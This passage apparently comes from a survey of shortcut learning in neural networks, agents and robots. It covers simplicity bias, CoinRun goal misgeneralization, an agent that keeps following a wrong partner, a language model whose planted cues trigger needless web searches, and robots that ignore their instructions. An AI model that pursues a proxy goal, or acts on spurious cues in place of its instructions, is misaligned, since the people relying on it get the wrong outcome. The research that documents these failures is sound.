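If the controls never swap, Z is constant and a cue has no uncertainty to remove. In a related case, Z takes many values but is fixed for each training item. Suppose the agent trains on 100 levels, each with its own wall pattern and a permanent control setting. An agent that recognises a level can recall its setting. The section on narrow training sets defines this kind of memorisation in information-theoretic terms.

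| Corridor variant | Why the cue is enough in training | Rule that always succeeds | Change that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue walls for normal controls, red for swapped | The designer chose colour and setting together | Read the colour | Repaint the walls |
| A display prints the setting | The setting controls the display | Read the display | Remove the display |
| The controls never swap | Only one setting occurs | Press the button named in the instruction | Swap the controls |
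| 100 levels, each with a fixed setting | Each level always has the same setting | Recognise the level and recall its setting | Use new levels |

An agent can work out the setting from the scenery with either the painted walls or the 100 levels. The colour rule will also work in a new corridor if the same designer builds it with the same colour code, but memorising 100 unrelated patterns doesn't help with the next one. Memorising also takes one rule for each level and instruction, which is 200 rules here and more with a larger training set, while the colour code always takes four.

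### Why training tends to settle on the cue

The condition shows when a shortcut can match inference, but not which of the two an agent will learn. At r = 1, following the colour earns the same reward with or without correction, so which one the agent learns depends on the network and how training changes it. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and other networks that learn to assign labels, which are easier to control in experiments than agents.

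*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label in training, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Availability as well as predictivity affects what networks learn, so they may rely on a cue even when a more predictive feature is present.

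Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, show that a network can rely on a simple, imperfect cue even when perfect but more complex cues are available. They gave each training example 50 numbers. A single threshold on one number predicted the label 95 per cent of the time. Each of the other 49 predicted the label perfectly, but positive and negative examples alternated along it in seven bands, so a network needed six thresholds to use it. Small networks trained on these data reached 94 to 95 per cent accuracy on new examples. Shuffling the simple number across examples reduced accuracy to 49.8 per cent, about chance. Shuffling the other 49 instead made no difference.

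The networks could learn the harder features, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy without the simple number. With it, their accuracy on the training distribution was five percentage points lower, and tuning the learning rate and other settings did not close the gap. Shah and colleagues call this tendency to rely on the simpler feature simplicity bias.

They found the same pattern in pictures of a handwritten digit stacked above a vehicle, where zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Several standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on vehicles alone. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later proved that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the direction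 that separates them, however many more complex features there are.

Simplicity here means the number of thresholds, which is hard to apply to a control setting. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) uses a hard feature that is closer to the corridor. It is the XOR of two inputs, which is true when they differ and false when they agree, so neither input is informative on its own. The XOR feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and the researchers varied how often an easy feature matched it. When the easy feature matched the label 80 per cent of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the more predictive XOR feature.

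The control setting is also an XOR, since the controls are swapped exactly when the direction the agent pressed differs from the direction it moved. An agent that infers the setting has to compute this XOR from earlier steps and combine the result with the instruction. An agent that uses wall colour only has to combine the colour with the instruction, and both are visible at the fork. The colour rule therefore takes one fewer step of computation and needs no memory.

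Hermann and Lampinen also found that how easily a feature can be read from an untrained network helps predict whether the trained network will use it. They made some images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well, and others in which shape and texture did. After training, networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. This matched how easily a simple classifier could read these features from the network before training. In some cases, the less strongly represented feature became harder to read than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

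A cue's size in the input also affects how much a network relies on it. In one experiment by Hermann and colleagues, one feature was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent, but the less reliable feature was 64 times larger. Networks relied on the larger feature more than the best statistical classifier would, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. The same happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where a network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide. Painted walls would have the same advantage for an agent that sees through a camera, because they fill so much of the image.

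Their theory makes the trade-off explicit for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's scale in the input and μ rises with its predictivity. Predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 correspond to μ = 1.28 and 1.04, so the network should be more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The theorem relies on approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, so a network is unlikely to switch from one feature to the other at exactly that ratio.

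Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse a different source of availability, the share of training examples that a cue covers. They use the neural tangent kernel, which describes mathematically how a very wide network changes during training. The network's error splits into components, and component i shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλᵢt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λᵢ depends on the data and the network. The components with the largest λ therefore shrink fastest.

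Suppose the data form four clusters, each with a variance of 0.1 in every direction, whose centres lie at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another. Two clusters follow the cue and contain 47.5 per cent of the examples each, while the two that contradict it contain 2.5 per cent each. In Lim and colleagues' formulas, λ is 0.1 plus the cluster's share, or 0.575 for the large clusters and 0.125 for the small ones, so a linear network learns the direction of a large cluster 4.6 times as fast. The large clusters still have an advantage after training, because the best linear solution weights each direction by the cluster's share divided by λ, which is about 0.83 for the large clusters and 0.20 for the small ones.

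If all the points in a cluster were identical, every weight would be 1 and the imbalance would disappear. This helps reconcile the result with Hermann and colleagues' proof that linear networks have no availability bias. That proof assumes very little spread within classes and concerns a feature's scale rather than its share of the examples. Lim and colleagues' theorems cover only linear networks, but they also ran experiments on standard image collections with a deeper network and found that shortcut features were less predictive than the intended ones but more available.

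Researchers disagree about what causes shortcuts. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) attributes them to the tendency of standard training to find the boundary with the widest margin, or gap, between the classes. In its linear example, the network classifies most examples by the shortcut and overfits to the rest, even though a perfectly reliable feature is available. The final training loss is around 10⁻⁹, so the network has not got stuck on a poor solution. Margins may explain some cases but probably not all, because Lim and colleagues show that a shortcut can still dominate when the margin is controlled, and Shah and colleagues' networks used the simplest feature even though combining several would have given a wider margin.

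If a network can overfit by memorising the few examples where the cue fails, those examples no longer give it an incentive to infer the hidden variable. In the corridor, memorising them would require something in view that distinguishes the episodes with the wrong colour from the others.

Experiments with robots give more direct evidence about agents. When Gerigk and colleagues swapped the camera angles of two tasks, the model π0 followed the angle instead of the instruction in 99 per cent of episodes. SmolVLA did not take the shortcut, but it completed the instructed task only 10 per cent of the time. With a physical robot, they first linked the task to the colour of a cup, and one version of SmolVLA followed the cup in 17.5 per cent of the mismatched episodes. This rose to 100 per cent when one of the tasks also had a blue towel in the background during training. Each figure comes from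 a single trained model and 40 episodes, but the increase fits the idea that large, obvious cues are easier to learn.

### Is reading a cue also inference?

One could object that an agent that reads the wall colour does infer the control setting, just from different evidence. A Bayesian who knew the training distribution would use the colour too, as with the panel.

The objection is right about rationality, and Hermann and colleagues allow for this in their measurements. When two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier relies on the shortcut to some extent, so they count only the reliance beyond that as bias. Going from paint to controls is an inference in the everyday sense of the word.

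The two agents behave differently once the link between wall colour and controls changes. Suppose both were trained at r = 0.98. Repainting the walls at random lowers the score of the agent that only follows the colour from 0.98 to 0.5, and that of the agent that also corrects itself from 0.9996 to 0.99. Swapping the two colours instead lowers the first agent's score to 0.02 and the second's to about 0.98. The second agent does better because its internal state responds to the controls as well as to the colour.

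A Bayesian agent behaves like the second agent. If it sees blue walls, presses "up" and moves down, the probability it assigns to normal controls falls from 0.98 to zero. When the evidence is noisier, the change takes longer. In the tiger problem, suppose a lamp marks the tiger's door correctly 98 per cent of the time and points to the left. One growl from the right lowers the probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.90, a second to 0.60 and a third to 0.21. An agent that only reads the lamp would stay at 0.98 however many growls it heard.

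Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, state a stricter standard for robot policies. If u is the feature that should determine the action a, and v is the shortcut feature, the intended policy satisfies

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

This condition reverses the one at the start of this section, where the best action depended on the cue alone and the hidden variable added nothing. If the cue and the variable determine each other in training, both conditions hold there, and the data cannot show whether a policy should follow the cue or the variable. Requiring actions to depend on u alone is reasonable when the robot can see u, such as the shape and position of an object. It is too strict when u is hidden, because the correcting agent rightly uses the colour to choose its first press. A fairer requirement is that the cue stops affecting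 the agent's actions once the agent has decisive evidence about the variable.

At r = 1, even the Bayesian comparison gives no answer. An agent that has learned that blue walls always go with normal controls assigns swapped controls a probability of zero. If it then presses "up" and moves down, updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Two agents with identical beliefs about every training episode can still differ here if only one has a way to respond when the colour is wrong. That response must come from something other than these episodes, such as broader training or the design of the network.

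Trained networks also rely on cues more than a Bayesian would. The best classifier for Shah and colleagues' data would have used the perfect features and ignored the simple one. Hermann and colleagues found a milder over-reliance on the background in photographs of land and water birds combined with land or water backgrounds. The bird itself predicted the label 99 per cent of the time. As they made the background more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more steeply than it would have for an optimal classifier. That accuracy rose when they made the bird larger, removed patches of the background or took the colour out of the background.

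## Spurious correlates: cues that accompanied the hidden variable in training

Many training sets, like the bird photographs, contain cues that correlate with the right answer only because of how someone collected or built the examples. Researchers have found such cues in video games, language models, robots and medical imaging. They planted some on purpose and found others by accident.

In several of these cases, the agent can see the thing it ought to respond to, such as a coin or a written instruction, but it cannot see that the reward depends on that thing rather than on something else that always accompanies it in training. The hidden variable is then the goal itself, and the agent's only evidence about it is the pattern of training rewards.

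### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents handle new levels. The player starts at the far left, gets past obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game CoinRun to find out which goal an agent learns. They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. The levels varied too much for a fixed series of moves to work, so the agents had to learn to run, jump and dodge. But an agent would have earned the same reward whether it was trying to get the coin or to reach the end of the level.

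The researchers then put the coin in random places in new levels. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that only runs right will pick up some coins by accident, so its score needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that chose at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent. They think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid obstacles. They also show it jumping at the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

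Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent with a different design and found that it earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible. But by Langosco and colleagues' baseline, their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

The agents in the original experiment had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin had no discernible effect on them. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently, the actor had learned to go right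 and the critic had learned to value being at the wall. When several cues coincide in training, two parts of the same agent can learn to rely on different ones.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often in the test, and more often still when the share was larger. The incentive to learn to go for the coin was small. By Armstrong and colleagues' baseline, an agent that always ran right would miss about 45 per cent of the coins in the altered levels, and so lose only about 0.9 per cent of the available training reward.

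Such rare exceptions may have been enough because the intended solution was easy to learn. The coin is visible, so an agent can head for it without remembering anything. In the corridor task, by contrast, an agent has to notice the result of a move and remember it.

Varying the coin's usual position can also help. Shah, Varma and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of each training level, and their agent then coped with coins anywhere in a level. A similar change was less effective in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

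### A partner who always knows the way

Shah, Varma and colleagues describe a game with a hidden variable in the stricter sense. An agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with every episode. It gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. In training, the agent sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order but might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

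The hidden variable is the correct order for visiting the spheres, and the cue is the partner's path. The two matched in training because every partner was an expert. In the test, an "anti-expert" visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a policy of random moves.

The agent had the evidence it needed to stop following its partner, because its observations included its recent rewards. An agent that corrects itself, like the one that follows the wall colour, would have followed the partner to the first wrong sphere, noticed the penalty and started to explore. But no partner in training had ever been wrong, so the agent had never gained by doubting one. The training method may also have drawn the agent's attention to the partner, since it included a separate task of predicting the partner's position.

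The agent came from a project on learning from others, and nobody designed the game to produce this failure. The fix proposed in that project was to train with a wider range of partners.

### A label that triggers a web search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted cues in the training data of a language model that could search the web and run Python code. The hidden variable was whether a question called for a search. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 500 factual and 500 mathematics questions, rewarding each correct final answer.

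In each training run, one cue appeared in all the factual questions and none of the mathematics questions. The three cues were a line that looked like a label from a web index, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between a pair of tags. None of them affects whether a question needs a search. The test used the same mathematics questions with and without the cue, so any difference in how often the model searched came from the cue. These questions came from DeepMath, the source of the mathematics questions in training, and GSM8K, a separate set.

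| Cue in training | DeepMath searches, cue present | DeepMath searches, cue absent | GSM8K searches, cue present | GSM8K searches, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Reference label | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

When trained without cues, the same model searched on at most 4 per cent of these questions, whether or not the test included a cue.

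In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues added code-related cues, such as the first line of a Python script, to the mathematics questions, but the model hardly increased its use of Python on factual questions. During training, the model had become much better at the factual questions but had made almost no progress in mathematics. They suggest that the model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well.

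The cue's meaning also mattered. Code-related cues on the factual questions raised the rate of needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. The evidence about skill is weaker, because the model learned only one of the two tasks and each training run used a single random seed.

The model also learned the shortcut from an imperfect cue. When 80 per cent of the training questions with the answer-format instruction were factual and the rest were mathematical, the instruction still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points, about half the 21.7-point rise when all of them were factual. At 70 per cent the effect was gone. In CoinRun, far fewer exceptions were enough to make a large difference, with the coin moved in just 2 per cent of levels.

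The difference may lie in how much reward a mistake loses. An agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward for that level. The language model's reward depended only on its final answer, so it could search unnecessarily, ignore the results and still get the full reward. If a mistake loses almost no reward, training puts little pressure on the model to abandon the cue, even if the cue is often wrong.

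To discourage needless searches, Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and they deducted half the reward for a correct answer for each unnecessary call. Searches on mathematics questions fell to 0.3 per cent or less even when the cue was present, with little or no loss of accuracy. They report this result only for mathematics questions, so it is unclear whether the model still searched when a factual question required it.

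### Robots that act on the scene

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The robot has to work out which task someone wants done. The instruction states the task, but the robot can ignore it if the scene alone is enough to identify the task.

Collecting demonstrations is expensive, so training sets tend to have few backgrounds, textures and lighting conditions, as Tong and colleagues note. Gerigk and colleagues add that the camera may shift slightly between recordings of different tasks. If every task has its own scene, the image alone determines the right movement and the instruction adds no information.

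Gerigk and colleagues swap the visual cues of two tasks and define the shortcut rate as the share of swapped episodes in which the robot attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training. In the camera-angle experiment, they count a shortcut if the gripper is nearer the wrong bowl when it first closes. An episode in which the robot fumbles counts as neither a success nor a shortcut, so SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of zero in this experiment even though it failed nine times in ten.

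In a second simulation, the robot had to put a cube on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right. During training, the background was brown for the left mat and white for the right. The table gives results from both simulations before and after a remedy called task scrubbing.

| Cue | Model | Success, cues as in training | Success, cues exchanged | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | SmolVLA | 62% → 74% | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% |
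| Camera angle | π0 | 70% → 69% | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% |
| Camera angle | π0.5 | 66% → 45% | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% |
| Background | SmolVLA | 98% → 95% | 5% → 86% | 0% → 0% |
| Background | π0 | 94% → 85% | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% |
| Background | π0.5 | 97% → 57% | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% |

Before the remedy, π0.5 succeeded in 97 per cent of the cube episodes with the original backgrounds and in none with the backgrounds exchanged.

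To see where the cue takes effect, Gerigk and colleagues blocked information from the image or the instruction at one layer of the network at a time. In the early layers, the image shifted the planned action towards the task associated with the cue. In SmolVLA's later layers, the instruction shifted the action back, but in models that took the shortcut, this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

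Task scrubbing adds a small classifier during training that predicts the task from the image features, and trains the part of the network that produces those features to make the classifier fail. Because the features keep changing, the instruction becomes a more stable indicator of the task than they are. Scrubbing does not remove the cue, since a new classifier could still predict the task from the image features after training, even in models that no longer acted on the cue.

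Scrubbing also worked on a physical robot. When the cup's colour and a towel in the background both served as cues, SmolVLA followed the scene in 27.5 per cent of exchanged episodes, so it was not immune to shortcuts after all. Scrubbing reduced this to zero and raised SmolVLA's success rate from 47.5 to 92.5 per cent.

The method is less reliable for π0.5, whose shortcut rate stayed at about 90 per cent in one of three training runs with the camera-angle cue. Gerigk and colleagues also chose how strongly to scrub partly by how well a model did with the cues swapped, which a designer could do only if they already suspected a particular cue.

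### What the robot benchmark missed

Researchers widely use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, to compare vision-language-action models. The best models succeed in well over 90 per cent of episodes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from imperceptibly small shifts in the objects' starting positions.

They tried larger changes on three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle had been. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements as before.

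Moving the objects usually reduced success to zero, except that π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one group of tasks. These results show two different problems. A robot that still performs the task when the instruction is "xxx" is taking the task from the scene. A robot that reaches for where the bottle used to be may be replaying a memorised movement, a shortcut that the section on narrow training sets covers.

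*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction in the robot benchmark with a generic command such as "do something". A version of π0 with an added method for steering it by language still succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time on average.

The average combines very different results from LIBERO's four groups of tasks. In the Goal group, all the tasks share the same objects and layout, so the robot cannot tell from the picture which one it should do. The table lists these results beside figures from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which tested OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, with changed instructions.

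| Task group | π0 variant, told to "do something" | OpenVLA-OFT, changed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Spatial | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| Long | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| Goal | 5.4% | 53.2% |

The two columns come from different models, but both have their highest figure in the Object group and their lowest in the Goal group. Changing the instruction reduces performance most in the group where the robot most needs the instruction. The 99 per cent in the Object group is weak evidence that OpenVLA-OFT understands varied language, because a robot that ignored the instruction could have scored about as well.

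*LIBERO-Plus* also varied the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. Across all seven kinds of change, OpenVLA succeeded 15.6 per cent of the time on average and OpenVLA-OFT 69.6 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time with new backgrounds but only 31.9 per cent with new starting positions for the robot.

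Newer models do considerably better. In *RoboSeed* (2026), one model scores 96.75 per cent on the original benchmark and 80.03 per cent on LIBERO-Plus without further training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2 and 87.8 per cent for another. The collapse that Zhou and colleagues found in 2025 is no longer typical under changes of this kind. But a robot that ignores its instructions will be unaffected by rewording if the task and scene stay the same. Zhou and colleagues say the same about their own results, and think overfitting explains much of the models' apparent robustness to reworded instructions. A tester who wants to know whether a robot follows instructions has to ask for something the scene does not suggest, as Gerigk and colleagues did.

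### Hospitals and rulers in medical images

Some early warnings came from work on medical image classifiers. In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. According to a summary by Shah, Varma and colleagues, the system was more likely to report pneumonia in images from hospitals whose patients were in worse health. The hidden variable is the disease, and the cue is whatever in the image identifies the hospital. The two are correlated because some hospitals have sicker patients than others.

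In a made-up example, a developer collects equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals. At the first, 30 per cent of the patients have pneumonia, and at the second, only 2 per cent do. A classifier that recognises only the hospital gives every image from the first a higher score than every image from the second. If one patient with pneumonia and one without are picked at random from the whole collection, the classifier ranks the one with pneumonia higher about 76 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

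New images from the same two hospitals would give the same 76 per cent. The developer can expose the shortcut by testing each hospital separately, because the classifier gives every patient at a given hospital the same score and so falls to 50 per cent. Testing at a third hospital would probably expose it too.

A doctor might also start with the hospital, because pneumonia is more common at the first one, but would then examine the lungs, which the classifier in the example never does.

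Narla and colleagues noticed in 2018 that their skin-cancer classifier was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, probably because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier produced the same effect deliberately. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf appeared with snow. It then labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow.

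### Did these agents fail?

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* states the goal of CoinRun as "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". An agent that runs to the end achieves this in every training level. Nothing in its training indicated that the coin mattered rather than the end of the level, so one can fairly argue that the agent learned a correct solution and the researchers then changed the task.

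Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. They say the training levels don't fully specify how situations map to rewards, so goal misgeneralization is unavoidable unless the learning algorithm's inductive bias happens to match what the designer wants. In one maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training gave no reason to prefer shape to colour, and they call the result misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designer wanted lines.

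An example from Shah, Varma and colleagues shows the same ambiguity in numbers. An assistant learns to book flights for a user called Alice by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that explain her past choices. Let these weights be c, s and n. Alice chose a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. A second set of choices was similar. Together they require only that

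3c ≥ s,  n ≥ c + s  and  c + n ≥ s

Alice dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3, which satisfy the conditions. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 also satisfy them, but describe someone who likes expensive night flights. An assistant using this second set can explain every choice it has seen, yet it then books the worst flight available. Both sets fit because Alice's strong dislike of stops is enough to explain all her choices.

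More careful analysis of the training data would not settle such a case. Armstrong and colleagues tested an algorithm that was given some new CoinRun levels without rewards and then formed two candidate goals, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. A person had to choose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected 71.70 per cent of the randomly placed coins. The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary, but the information needed to choose the goal clearly came from outside the original training.

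The objection is therefore a good reason to be careful with the word "failed", but the agent still had not inferred that the reward depended on the coin. When the coin moved, the agent's route did not follow it. Calling this a failure also implies that the agent was meant to handle levels with the coin elsewhere, and the designer has to specify that, through the training data or in some other way.

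The objection is weaker when the training rewards distinguish the goals. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples, which earned reward, and shields, which earned nothing but protected it from monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept prioritizing shields over apples. It had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, so its experience contained the information it needed, but pursuing the wrong goal had lost it very little reward during training. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake.

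The objection also doesn't apply to the agent that followed the anti-expert. The rule for scoring spheres was the same as in training, and each penalty was evidence that the partner was wrong. That evidence was already in the agent's observations, and using it didn't require guessing what the designers wanted.

The robots are an intermediate case. Following the scene worked perfectly on the training data, just as running right did in CoinRun. But "pick up the salad dressing" has a meaning independent of the demonstrations, and designers build these robots on networks pretrained on language so that they can use that meaning. A robot is not using it if it does the same thing when the instruction is replaced with "xxx".

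## Leaked cues: inputs that carry the answer

A robot that uses the scene to tell which task to do depends on scenes and tasks staying paired as they were in training. A leaked cue, like the debugging display in the corridor, can be more reliable, because the way the task was built, recorded or sampled puts the answer in the input.

Training on more varied levels can break the link between wall colour and controls, but an agent that reads the display still has no reason to test the controls. The designer has to remove the display or scramble its output.

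Fresh test episodes contain the leak too, so testing on them doesn't reveal it. Researchers have often found leaks by accident, or by removing an input the task seemed to need.

### Questions that give away their answers

In embodied question answering (EmbodiedQA), an agent starts at a random place in a simulated house and has to answer a question such as "What color is the car?" It sees only through its own camera, so it should have to find the car and look at it.

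Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, tested models that answered questions about a house without seeing it. One gave the most common answer to each question in the training set and was right 48.45 per cent of the time. Another averaged the question's word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) and fed the result to a simple classifier. Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019), in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, compared this classifier with agents that explore the house, including a simple agent of their own.

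| Model | Correct, starting 0.94 m from the object | Correct, starting 5.39 m away | Correct, starting 11.01 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only classifier | 50.34% | 50.34% | 50.34% |
| PACMAN, an exploring agent | 50.21% | 42.26% | 40.76% |
| Neural Modular Control, an exploring agent | 53.58% | 46.21% | 44.32% |
| Wu and colleagues' exploring agent | 52.91% | 48.01% | 47.29% |

The exploring agents beat the classifier only when they started about a metre from the object, and even then PACMAN did not.

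The test houses were new, but 927 of the 933 test questions also appeared in training. Many questions also had one answer much more common than the others. For example, half the answers to a question about the colour of the bathtub were "grey".

EmbodiedQA had tried to prevent this by removing questions whose answers had a normalised entropy below 0.5. Normalised entropy is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum, so it equals 1 when all the answers are equally common. The threshold was too lenient, because a question with two possible answers passes even if one of them is right 88 per cent of the time.

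This is a borderline leak. Repainting the bathtubs would break the link between "bathtub" and "grey", as with the painted corridor, but the link came from how the designers sampled and filtered the questions. It reached the agent through the question itself, which the designers had meant only as a request for information. The classifier did much worse where the answers were more varied. It correctly answered 53.31 per cent of colour questions and 51.72 per cent of location questions, but only 9.09 per cent of questions about what was next to, above or below an object. Those questions were also rare in training.

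Anand and colleagues conclude that the exploring agents did not make effective use of what they saw. One reason was that they seldom reached the object. Wu and colleagues' agent was the best of these three, but when it started 11.01 metres away, it finished only 2.36 metres closer on average. When Anand and colleagues gave a similar model the last five images from the shortest route to the object, it answered 56.5 per cent of the questions correctly, about six percentage points more than without images.

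Wu and colleagues recommend scoring an agent's progress towards the object as well as its answers. The question-only model makes no progress, so the progress score distinguishes it from agents that explore. However, an agent could walk up to the bathtub and still answer "grey" based only on the question.

The IQUAD V1 dataset avoided the problem. Its questions ask whether an object is present, how many there are (from zero to three), or whether one object is inside another. The designers arranged the objects at random, so the same question can have different answers in different rooms. Guessing is right half the time on presence and containment questions and a quarter of the time on counting questions, or 41.7 per cent on average.

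In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) trained models on each dataset with one or both inputs. They gave the models the visual information that a successful explorer would have gathered, so the models only had to answer the questions.

| Input | EmbodiedQA, new houses | IQUAD V1, new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 19.8% | 41.7% |
| Question only | 48.8% | 41.7% |
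| Visual information only | 44.2% | 43.5% |
| Both | 64.0% | 88.3% |

On EmbodiedQA, a model given only the question achieved about two thirds of the full model's advantage over always guessing the most common answer, but on IQUAD V1 it achieved none. The 44.2 per cent scored with images alone may partly reflect a second leak, because the shortest route ends at the object the question is about, which hints at the question.

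### Routes that give away the turns

In the Room-to-Room task, an agent follows written directions through photographs of real buildings. An instruction might be to turn left at the couch, which should require the agent to recognise the couch.

Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Looking?*, trained two of the best models of the time with and without the photographs. In new buildings, one model, Speaker-Follower, stopped within three metres of the goal in 35.2 per cent of episodes without photographs and 29.0 per cent with them. For the other, Self-Monitoring, the figures were 39.7 and 40.5 per cent. In the training buildings, however, the photographs raised Self-Monitoring's success rate from 36.1 to 62.8 per cent.

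The simulator's map leaks cues about the route. An agent can move only between fixed viewpoints, and the simulator lists the possible moves at each one. If the route has only one place to turn left, the agent can follow an instruction like "turn left at the couch" without seeing the couch. The training photographs came from only 61 buildings, so the agents may also have learned what particular staircases and couches looked like, which would not help them in other buildings.

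How much the photographs help also depends on the training method. When Thomason and colleagues kept an older model on the correct route throughout training, it succeeded in new buildings 22.1 per cent of the time without photographs and 19.6 per cent with them. When they let it follow its own choices during training, it succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time without photographs and 21.8 per cent with them. Speaker-Follower was also trained on its own choices, but still did slightly better without photographs.

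Hu and colleagues left the leak in place and made the visual information easier to use. They added object names from a separate recognition system and weighted the sighted and blind parts of the agent equally in choosing each move. The combined agent succeeded in 51.9 per cent of episodes in new buildings. It could still read turns off the map, but it now also got more from the photographs.

### The expert's last action

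Imitation learning trains an agent on recordings of an expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see at the time.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate a danger of this method with two networks that learn to drive. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks predict the recorded actions well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on. (This is a thought experiment, so there are no measurements.)

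The network should infer from the road whether to brake, but the image also includes a brake light that the car's wiring turns on when the expert brakes. The light therefore leaks the expert's decision. Once the expert has started to brake, the network can use the light to identify nearly every frame in which the braking continues. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

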